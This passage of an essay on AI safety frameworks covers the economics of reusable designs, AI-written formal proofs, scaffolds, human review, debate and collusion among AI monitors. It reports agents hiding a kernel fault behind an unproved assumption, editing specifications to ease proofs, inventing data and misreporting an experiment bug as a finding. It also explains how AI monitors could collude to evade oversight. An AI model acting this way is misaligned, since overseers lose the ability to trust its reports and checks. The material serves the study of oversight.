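If N·p0·L is below k, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, so the best outlay is zero.

As an illustration, let k be $1 million, p0 be 1%, L be $1 million and c be zero.

| Uses | Best outlay | Chance of failure per use | Cost per use, including expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $2.3 million | 1 in 1,000 | $3,300 |
| 1,000,000 | $9.2 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 |

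Careful design becomes worth its cost after 100 uses. When the number of uses rises from a thousand to a million, it is worth spending four times as much on the design, which makes each use a thousand times safer. A level of care that would be absurdly expensive for ten uses costs about $9 per use when a million people share it.

Even if a design is used only once, care can be worth the money when failure would be expensive. For a single project whose failure would cost $10 billion, the best amount to spend on care is $4.6 million, but that cost can't be shared with other projects.

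### Costs that stay with every use

Reuse spreads the cost of a design over many uses, which is a good answer to critics who say that frameworks take too much engineering. At a million uses, a competitor who skips the careful design saves only about $9 a use. Even if other people bear all the losses that result, a small fine on the competitor or slightly cheaper insurance for those who use the careful design could cancel that advantage.

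Reuse is a much weaker answer to Gwern's argument about time. Waiting for a person is part of the running cost per use, c, which stays the same however many people use the design. If each use takes $50 of a reviewer's time, a million uses bring the cost per use down only to about $60. Reuse therefore favours frameworks built from fixed limits and automatic checks over frameworks that need human approval at every step.

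Reuse also helps the people who build agents, because an AI company trains a model once and spreads the cost over all its customers. Both sides of the argument can therefore cite falling costs. But the framework's designers only need their extra cost per use to become small, and reuse does this for the fixed part of that cost.

### A kernel proof in 102 days

AI can also reduce the effort of producing a design in the first place. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich, computer scientists at MIT, describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code. Unlike the verified version of seL4, it runs on several processor cores at once and includes a file system.

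Copies of Claude wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of specifications and proofs, and other tools generated another 330,000 lines. The proof checker Rocq then checked everything. The project took 102 days from the first idea and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus cloud machine rental. It uncovered 11 faults in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel.

The $3,000 leaves out the largest cost, the time of two experts. If both had worked on all 102 days, they would have spent 204 person-days, or roughly one working year. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. The saving is probably large, but the ratio of 20 to 1 is only a rough guide, because the two proofs cover different properties and the xv6 project could build on an existing model of the processor and a logic that other researchers had developed.

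The authors typed 6,058 prompts. Half had 13 words or fewer and typically asked an agent to finish a particular proof. The long ones mostly told the agents which concepts to use, because the agents were bad at finding these. When the agents first worked on the file system, they reasoned about the raw contents of the disk, and their specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The authors made them define files and directories first, and then the agents could finish.

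Sometimes an agent added definitions for days without getting closer to a result. Kaashoek and Zeldovich would then stop it, throw away its work and state the goal more precisely. Three parts of the proof needed three attempts. The authors admit that in each case they had not fully understood the problem they were setting. Much of the human effort therefore went into working out what to ask for.

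The agents also took shortcuts. One missed a fault in the kernel, then changed the code and added an unproved assumption that hid the fault. Others altered specifications to make the proofs easier, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files and stated which files the agents could edit.

The most serious mistake was in a theorem about recovering from power cuts. It assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover files that users had saved. Rocq accepted the proof because it was correct for the theorem as written. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the authors had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished. The final version covers saved files.

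### What the proof assumes and what changes cost

Nobody has proved that the processor model, or the authors' own model of the memory, disk and other devices, matches real hardware. Users must also trust Rocq, the translation of the processor model into Rocq's language, and the script that converts the kernel's machine code. To understand the main theorem in full, a reader would need to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and 21,000 lines of the processor model, which is still far less than 1.6 million lines.

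The theorem covers only what the system must never do. A kernel that never displayed anything would satisfy it, although anyone can run xv6 and see that it produces output. The theorem also does not rule out one program learning another's secrets.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the kernel had gained a new check and its specification had to change. The 25 updates they could measure used less than 2% of the project's agent time. Three updates to the processor model took between 0.8 and 10.9 hours each.

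This weakens the objection that people must redo much of the engineering whenever something changes. But most of these updates only moved code to new addresses, which is tedious for people and easy for agents. Adding a new kind of permission to seL4 was a much deeper change. In the xv6 project, changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work, even with AI.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that a model small enough to run on an organisation's own computers proved 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27% on a smaller set. The researchers gave the model each theorem and the relevant definitions, so they tested only its ability to write proofs.

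Exact savings are hard to measure. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Hickey describes using AI agents to design and verify a computer chip and its software in five weeks. He measured how much verification added to the cost, then withdrew the figure the same day because another run changed it by a factor of 52.

If AI made care ten times cheaper, k in the earlier example would fall from $1 million to $100,000. At 1,000 uses, the best amount to spend on care would drop from $2.3 million to about $460,000, and the chance of failure would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Care would begin to pay for itself after ten uses instead of 100. Cheaper engineering should therefore lead people to buy safer designs as well as cheaper ones, at least when they bear the cost of failures.

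### Scaffolds that a strong model writes once

Most frameworks will not come with a proof, but AI can reduce the one-time effort of building those too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which had to answer 3,900 questions about what people in short stories and household scenes believe or want. Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers, wrote a scaffold and tested it on the samples. It then studied the mistakes and tried again, usually about five times, after which it had no further part in the work.

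| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 0.49 |
| The larger GPT-5.4 alone | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with an AI-written scaffold, average of 57 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the best AI-written scaffold | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a human-designed scaffold | 0.94 |

All 57 scaffolds helped. The best ones moved much of the reasoning into ordinary code. In one set of questions, for instance, the answer often depended on whether a character had seen an object move, and a few rules could settle that without calling the model. As Qian and colleagues describe it, the strong model works out the rule once, and each answer after that takes little computation.

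The human-designed scaffold still scored highest. Its lead came from the harder questions, such as what one person thinks another person believes about a third, which are difficult to reduce to rules. The experiment shows that AI can use a small sample of examples to design a scaffold that achieves most of the human-designed scaffold's performance.

Copying a rule also copies its mistakes. Qian and colleagues found that a single logic error in a rule could change the score on a set of more than 1,000 questions by tens of percentage points. Scaffolds that relied on instructions to the model gave steadier results but smaller gains. They suggest building two or three scaffolds and keeping the one that does best on the samples. For a design that will be used heavily, this precaution adds relatively little work.

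### A library of certified parts

Few projects are identical, but many share parts. A vaccine plant and a brewery both need software that opens valves in the right order. In *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), Enyedi proposes libraries of human-certified software parts that programmers and AI agents would use to build larger systems.

A part would pass through four stages:

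1. Automatic checks confirm where the code came from, what other code it depends on and whether its description is complete.
2. Human reviewers examine its sensitive sections and consider how someone might abuse it.
3. Testers run it in a sealed environment under a range of conditions.
4. The library publishes it with a level of assurance and a description that machines can read, including its permitted inputs, its outputs and what must always remain true.

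An AI agent could use only parts from the library, and only in combinations that their descriptions allow. The level of assurance required would depend on the part, so a temperature display might need only good testing, while the valve software might need a proof.

In the vaccine example, the certified valve software would already have limits, tests and a record of use in other plants. The chief engineer would still have to check that it suits his plant, but he would not need to commission new software. Reuse also gives Drexler's planning models safer earlier designs to draw on.

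Enyedi has not built such a library or tested whether it improves safety. Microsoft runs a narrower library for setting up cloud services, which shows that a company can maintain common standards across many parts. Nobody yet knows how to extend human review to thousands of parts, or which reviews could safely be automated. Based on the cost model, it seems best to start with parts that many systems use and whose failure would be expensive.

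Popular parts also attract attackers, so the chance of failure can rise with the number of uses. Enyedi describes how an attacker slowly won the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ, a program for compressing files, and then inserted a hidden way into other people's computers. Nearly 30,000 packages in two versions of Linux depended on XZ. In another case, attackers added malicious code to an update from the software company SolarWinds. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded it. The reliability of a certificate therefore depends on the people and machines that produce it, so a library would need several independent reviewers for each important part.

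### Old assumptions in new settings

A design that works in one setting can fail in another. Before the proof, people had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. QEMU starts with a certain memory feature on, but under the processor standard it should start off. The kernel never turned the feature on, so it worked on QEMU but could not have worked on a machine that followed the standard.

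The hardware models had similar gaps. Running 77 small tests on QEMU, a real circuit board and a simulated processor revealed 35 differences from the model. Some were harmless, but the model assumed the disk would carry out requests in order, and QEMU sometimes reordered them. Fixing this required correcting the model and redoing part of the proof.

Scaffolds can also fit one model better than another. When Qian and colleagues had AI build scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was already good at most of the questions, its average score rose from 0.76 to 0.87. But in nine of 20 comparisons on particular sets of questions, the scaffold lowered its score. A scaffold built for last year's model may make this year's model perform worse, so people need to test it again when they change models.

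In the cost model, N includes only the uses that one round of checking covers. If 1,000 uses fall into 50 settings so different that each needs its own design, each design has 20 uses, and with the earlier figures no amount of spending on care would be worthwhile. Real designs usually have much in common, so people would need to repeat only some of the work, but a large total number of uses can still be misleading.

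One-off tasks gain the least from reuse. A unique negotiation or a first experiment with a new virus has no later copies to spread the cost over and no record of earlier failures to learn from. People can still reuse parts, such as spending limits, access controls and laboratory procedures, but the part that makes the task unusual still needs new work, and it may be the hardest to check.

### When every copy fails at once

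In the example above, each of a million uses has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If the failures are independent, people should expect one failure on average, costing $1 million. If they all come from a flaw in the design, there is a one-in-a-million chance that every copy fails, costing $1 trillion. The formula gives the same average loss in both cases, but people should treat a shared flaw as worse because no insurer could pay for a failure of every copy and no unaffected users would be left to help.

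If a simultaneous failure made each loss ten times as bad, the best amount to spend would rise by only $2.3 million, or $2.30 per use. Extra protection would be cheap if further spending kept uncovering flaws at the same rate. But more testing of the same kind may never reveal a mistake that the tests share with the design. If such a flaw gave each use a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, it would add $100 to the cost of every use, and ordinary care would not remove the flaw.

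CrowdStrike, a security company, ran into such a flaw in July 2024. Its software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives small files that describe new kinds of attack. The files had positions for rules about 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch had done no harm. One new file had a specific rule there, so the software tried to read information that was not there, and Windows crashed. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024), a program meant to check such files had let this one through.

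In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on some of them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, about ten days after the crashes.

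The file had passed its check and earlier files of the same type had worked, but past success was poor evidence about a case that had never come up. Copying the file also turned a small mismatch into a worldwide failure within hours. The company now releases these files in stages, starting with a small group of machines. The Stack reports that the company has also given customers more control over when they receive them. If the company had stopped after sending the faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines it crashed, only 85,000 would have crashed.

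Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly. If a copied design for a vaccine plant had a flaw that slowly weakened the vaccine, a hundred plants might adopt the design before anyone noticed. Delaying a release can also do harm, since a computer has no protection against an attack until it receives the security file that describes it.

Another defence is to keep more than one design in use. If two separate designs each had half the uses, a flaw in one would leave the other half of the users working. In the example with a million uses, this would raise the cost from about $10 to $19 per use. At 1,000 uses, it would raise the cost from $3,300 to $5,200 per use. Keeping two designs is therefore most affordable for the designs that people copy most, where it also matters most. The two designs must differ in their assumptions, not just their wording.

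Agents have the same weakness, because millions of copies of one AI model share whatever faults its training produced. Doing without a framework would therefore not avoid the danger of shared flaws.

### Whether a framework written by AI is still human-designed

People can be the designers of a framework that AI mostly wrote if they made its important choices and had real alternatives. Similarly, a minister can be responsible for a law that civil servants drafted, provided that she understood what it would do and could have refused it. Counting lines is therefore a poor way to decide whether a framework is human-designed, even for the xv6 project, where agents wrote nearly all of the text, or the scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which other AI models wrote entirely.

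Hickey's project shows fairly clearly which choices to leave to a human. Hickey reviewed none of the proofs. He reserved for himself saying what he wanted, reading the statements the agents had proved, and taking any step he could not undo, such as buying things or submitting the chip design for manufacture. The agents prepared each irreversible step and then stopped. They could not weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.

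To help him read the results, the agents restated each theorem in simpler terms, and a proof checker confirmed that the restatement followed from the original. A restatement could therefore be weaker than the original theorem, but not stronger. He was engaged for about 37 of the 117 hours measured, so directing the agents was still a substantial job.

His example has limits. Hickey is a specialist in formal proof, and the manufacturer does not expect to deliver the chip until May 2027. In the first version he submitted, only 32% of the chip's basic memory elements came directly from designs the proof checker had approved. Agents wrote the rest in the usual way.

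People supply some parts of a framework only because AI is still bad at producing them. This is probably why Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to give their agents certain concepts, and better models may soon find such concepts themselves. People can hand over that work without losing control. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could leave most of the intermediate specifications to their agents without reading them closely, because errors in the specifications would have made the final proof fail.

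Other decisions should stay with people however capable AI becomes, because whoever makes them is in charge. People should decide what the system is for, which failures they will accept, and how much money and access it gets. They must also decide when to release a design, when to stop using it, and whether to allow it in a new setting. AI can draft options for these decisions and look for mistakes, but a person has to understand the final choice and be able to reject it. The faulty theorem about power cuts shows why a signature is not enough. Whether people can judge such statements at all is a separate problem.

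Reuse gives these few human decisions more influence. A ministry that copies another country's framework for vaccine plants also copies that country's judgement about how much risk patients should bear. Copying the valve software may be sensible, but the ministry should be able to see and change the judgement about risk.

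## Whether people can judge work they could not do

Frameworks rely on people to make a few important decisions well, which is doubtful when those decisions concern work they could not do themselves. Someone who could never have designed a vaccine, for example, may not be able to tell a good design from a bad one. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, most clearly in mathematics.

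### A proof that no person found

Lean is a program in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. Its core, a small program called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to understand why the proof works.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed it in 2009 to learn when quantum computers beat ordinary ones. The most famous quantum method, for factoring large numbers, exploits a hidden pattern in its input. Aaronson and Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could also answer yes-or-no questions about a random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer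 needs.

Other researchers had shown that after T looks, the chance that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one by estimating the polynomial's value. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

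A bit's influence is the average squared change in f when that bit is flipped, taken over all 16 possible strings. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The ordinary computer should read x₄ first because it has the most influence, then read the most influential bit of the simpler polynomial that remains, and so on. It can stop when no bit has much influence, because f is then almost constant.

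Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial that varies appreciably has at least one influential bit, however many bits there are. They proved that if the conjecture is true, this method needs few looks. PSI's system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the conjecture on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August then studied the proof and wrote a shorter explanation for other experts.

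Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, said that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because Lean had checked it and experts had gone through it. He had good reason to want both checks, because an attempted proof he blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

People had chosen the problem and worked out what a solution would imply. They also had to explain the result correctly, because people can draw the wrong conclusion even from a theorem that Lean has certified. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the result ended the dream of quantum supremacy, but as Aaronson pointed out, it has no effect on factoring or on simulating chemistry.

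### Proofs that people trust before they understand them

People can check a proof that they are far from understanding. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of 17 million lines that he had produced with Claude. He published no readable paper with it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said a paper would have run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. The real figure was about 60,000.

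A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Volunteers had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same raw proof.
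3. The code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The raw proof was valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth step needed several checkers because the kernel can have faults too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a checker that has been proved unable to accept a false proof. The volunteers used this checker on the Riemann hypothesis.

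Only the first step relied on people reading mathematics, and they did that reading before the proof existed. People are rarely in such a good position. However, someone who relies on such a proof learns that a statement is true without learning why. That is enough for an engineer who only needs the result, but mathematicians who want to extend it must work through the proof or ask AI again.

Independent checking also takes equipment. When Anthropic asked a blogger who writes about Lean to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. A regulator that has to borrow computers from the company it is checking is in a weak position.

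### Whether the statement says what people meant

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the same blog, gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance. But it also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

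A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. "Every batch stored below −300°C stays sterile for ten years" is true, because nothing can be colder than about −273°C. A proof of it would pass any checker, but the vaccine plant would learn nothing from it. The xv6 theorem about power cuts had a less obvious version of this fault. It was correct but did not cover the files users had saved.

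Longer statements are harder to judge. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considered Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that it was right. A successful proof is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it too easy to prove.

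People may also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the results it published in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw the code next to the paper could easily have thought so. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry to help with this. He explains that someone has to confirm that the proof passes the checker and adds no assumptions, and that the formal statement matches the informal description.

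Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a Lean proof of it does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, note that an AI system can change an argument while translating it into Lean. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but readers can't use it as evidence for each step in the paper. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, though people can clear up a particular ambiguity by asking the author.

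Hickey made such questions part of his method. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and his AI agents looked for gaps and contradictions, then interviewed him. His answers settled what the system had to do. He also fixed the tests for success before the work began, so that nobody could later change them to fit the result. These steps would help with the vaccine plant too, though a health minister may find it harder than a mathematician to say exactly what she wants.

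Reading is becoming the slow part of this work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people took roughly 20 work-years to write the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. That proof is about 500,000 lines long. AI wrote the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People can judge proofs produced at this pace only if the part they must read stays short.

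### From exact checks to results that come too late

Few tasks are as easy to check as a proof. The vaccine plant involves tasks of every kind, from the easiest to check to the hardest:

| How people can check the result | Example | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks it exactly | A proof that two valves never open together | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
| Engineers test it | A claim that a filter lasts a year | Rare failures and untested conditions |
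| Only experts can judge it | A choice between three plans for the plant | A mistake that persuades the experts too |
| The outcome comes too late | A bet on which diseases will matter in 20 years | Almost anything |

Tests can take a long time when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one filter in 1,000 fails, engineers need to test about 3,000 filters without a failure, because 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. Yudkowsky's DNA sequence for a cancer cure poses a similar problem. A laboratory could soon test whether the protein folds as predicted, but a rare side effect might not appear for years.

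People can sometimes make a task easier to check, for example by asking for a proof along with the software, or by asking the planners of a 20-year scheme what should happen in its first year if they are right. But the decisions that Drexler wants leaders to keep, such as what to build and which risks to accept, mostly belong in the last two rows. The successes in mathematics are least useful as evidence about these decisions.

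### What experts found when they graded real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. For each task, its staff listed the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work and graded the results by hand. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

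Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met this standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

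An earlier round shows why grading takes expertise. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models, and a reader unfamiliar with such experiments might well have believed it. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. They had also improved enough at simple charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

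These experts graded work they could do themselves, so their grades are believable but don't show how well they would judge work beyond their abilities. AI reviewers may not solve this problem either, because Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Judges who hear both sides

One proposal for judging stronger systems is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, chooses between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false argument is easier than producing a convincing one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

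*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used two AI models, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, to judge claims about COVID and the climate. A single adviser improved the judges' accuracy more than debate did when the adviser was right, but reduced it sharply when the adviser was confidently wrong. Debate was safer, especially for the smaller model.

Suppose a judge follows a single adviser 90% of the time, and the adviser is right with probability q. If the question has only two answers, the judge is right with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. This is 86% if the adviser is right 95% of the time, but 50% if the adviser is right half the time. If a debate left the judge 75% accurate in both cases, debate would be the better choice whenever q was below about 81%. Debate is therefore most useful when people don't know how reliable their adviser is.

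People seem to gain more from debate than weaker AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became substantially more accurate after debate. Among AI judges that the researchers had not deliberately misled beforehand, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-source models got worse. These AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, which left them little to gain. Adding AI judges to a group of people did not help significantly more than letting the people discuss the question among themselves. A ministry that replaced its human judges with cheap models could therefore lose most of the benefit of debate.

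How much debate helps also depends on what the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the judge could not see a passage that the debaters had read. Debate could beat consultancy there because it brought out the relevant evidence. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Some comparisons made consultancy look worse than it should because the adviser had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

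The vaccine plant's board could learn that a filter maker is running late by listening to two AI systems debate. But if the systems disagreed about the chemistry of the vaccine, the board might hear every relevant fact and still not know which system to believe. These experiments also used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so they can't directly show how well debate works when nobody knows the answer.

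### Why a high approval rate proves little

A person who signs off on every decision may still have no effective control. Control depends on the share of bad requests the reviewer catches, which the approval rate doesn't measure. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A careful reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%, the same rate as users of Claude Code. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only about one of the bad ones.

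Carefully checking AI's work can also take more time than using AI saves. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 48 people and several AI agents working on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. People were 24.3% more efficient when they used AI to help with their usual way of working, but 17.7% slower when they used it to automate the work, largely because they had to check and correct the results. The agents sometimes invented data to produce a plausible answer, or fetched a different file when they couldn't read the one provided. These were 2025 models, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but rarer mistakes also give reviewers less reason to look for them.

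People also do not reliably improve decisions when they work with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, most of them with much older systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and combining the two tended to worsen results when the AI was better than the people.

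A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI system can improve on its answers only if she knows when to trust her own judgement. Suppose the AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the reviewer answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 34 on average, and the AI is right on 27 of those. Accuracy falls to 70% if she always follows her own judgement and stays at 90% if she always defers to the AI. If she could pick out half of the seven cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong, and deferred in all the others, accuracy would rise to 93.5%. She might manage this if she had information that the AI lacked, such as that the road to the plant floods every spring.

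### A chief executive who cannot improve on the advice

Ngo argued on Thinking Complete that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy, or on the way another AI carries it out. He expected companies to merge their separate AI systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

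Rohin Shah replied that keeping a person involved need not slow a company down much. The AI adviser would do most of the thinking, and the person would only have to check that the advice made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services. Ngo answered that this would amount to letting the AI do as it liked while someone stood ready to stop it, and compared the AI's role to that of today's chief executives and the people's role to that of today's boards of directors.

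Shah thought people have significant control over today's chief executives. Ngo was less reassured, because chief executives pursue clear measures of success with very broad powers. He thought people might not be able to tell whether a successful AI chief executive respected moral limits or only followed them while public opinion required it. Shah agreed that an AI in this role would be risky, but he did not accept that AI services in general would pursue a long-term goal without limit.

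Ngo's comparison with boards is good, but it doesn't show that the people have lost control. Boards can dismiss chief executives, and sometimes do. To use that power well, they need independently audited accounts, rival companies to compare with, and time to act before the damage is permanent. If one AI system wrote the strategy, the progress reports and the audit, the board could still stop the system but might never learn of a reason to. So Shah's arrangement can work, as long as the people don't get all their information from the system they are supervising.

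The argument is also weaker for goals than for methods. The minister can decide how much risk patients should bear even if she can't improve on any of the AI's forecasts. But the shortlist she sees already limits that decision, so someone who wants her to make a real choice should also show her the options it leaves out.

The ministry could measure the board's control by slipping, say, 20 faulty proposals among the real ones over a year, with someone ready to stop any that the board approves. If the board catches 18, its approval is some evidence that a proposal is sound. If it catches two, the ministry should give the board more time or better information, or stop counting its approval as a safeguard. But the ministry can test the board only with flaws that somebody already understands, so even a board that passes might miss a mistake that no person could recognise. To guard against those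 mistakes, the plant needs limits that apply whatever the plan says, such as a cap on spending and a small first stage that people can reverse.

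## Whether a system can be trusted when its parts cannot

People who cannot judge a piece of work themselves will often ask other AI systems to check it. Those systems may also be wrong, or may help to hide a fault, and nobody can yet confirm that a model is honest by looking inside it. Drexler thinks people can do without that confirmation. An organisation can be more trustworthy than its members, and he expects the same of a system built from AI models, provided the models have reasons to expose one another.

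### Why collusion might not pay

Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky urged him to publish this idea around 1990. The version in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* assumes that every part of the system could be selfish and deceptive, and examines what would still make collusion a losing strategy. Collusion is hardest among many systems with different training and opposed aims, when each has few ways to communicate with the others, makes a single decision without seeing theirs, and can ruin the scheme by refusing to join.

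Developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the harder conditions. Competing planners produce better plans, varied critics catch more errors, and a model that does not change between tasks gives steadier results.

Suppose a monitor at the vaccine plant would get R for reporting a fraud, or G if it joined the fraud and the fraud succeeded. The fraud succeeds only if ten other systems also keep quiet, and each does so with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest. The probability that all ten keep quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the monitor can expect to gain more by joining than by reporting only if G is more than about 2.9 times R. But if the ten are copies of the monitor and see the same evidence, they will probably all choose as it does. If they do, the monitor gains more by joining whenever G is larger than R.

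Critics object that systems much smarter than people would notice that they all gain by cooperating, and might predict one another's choices well enough to cooperate without communicating. Drexler says the claim that such systems will inevitably collude is ill-founded. Neither side has a proof. The objection seems strong for two copies of one model in a debate, but much weaker for a large, varied group in which any member can stop the collusion.

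### What a second checker adds

Checkers can also fail together without colluding, by making the same mistake. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of faults get past all three. But suppose half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All three then miss the same 5% of faults, and their other misses rarely coincide, so about 5% of faults get through, 50 times as many as before. A fourth checker with the same blind spot would barely help.

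*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if their failures are perfectly correlated.

Real checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

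p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. For two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims, the formula gives 1% + 9% × ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge simple claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal signals as well as from their answers. With one way of reading the signals, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. In the example with 10% error rates, that difference would cut shared mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3%. The measured drop was just as small, from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the signals there was no drop.

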